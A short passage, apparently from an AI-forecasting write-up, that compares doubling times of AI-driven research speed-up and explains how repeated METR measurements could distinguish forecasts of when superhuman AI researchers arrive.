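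For the last step, the forecaster can compare the doubling times in the table. Starting from an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 3.5 months implies an uplift of about 12 by August 2027, five months implies about 6, and seven months implies about 4. If METR repeated its experiment with the same method, the results could distinguish a doubling time of 3.5 months from one of seven, because a bias that multiplies both measured gains by the same factor would not affect the growth rate.

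The forecasts from the methods in the group's November post diverge even sooner. The filtered version of the AI Futures Model gives a median date of February 2027 for SAR, while extrapolating the productivity gains reported by AI company staff gives mid-2028. If METR repeated its Anthropic assessment in the spring and found that AI was still speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.7, February 2027 would look much too early, but mid-2028 would still be possible.
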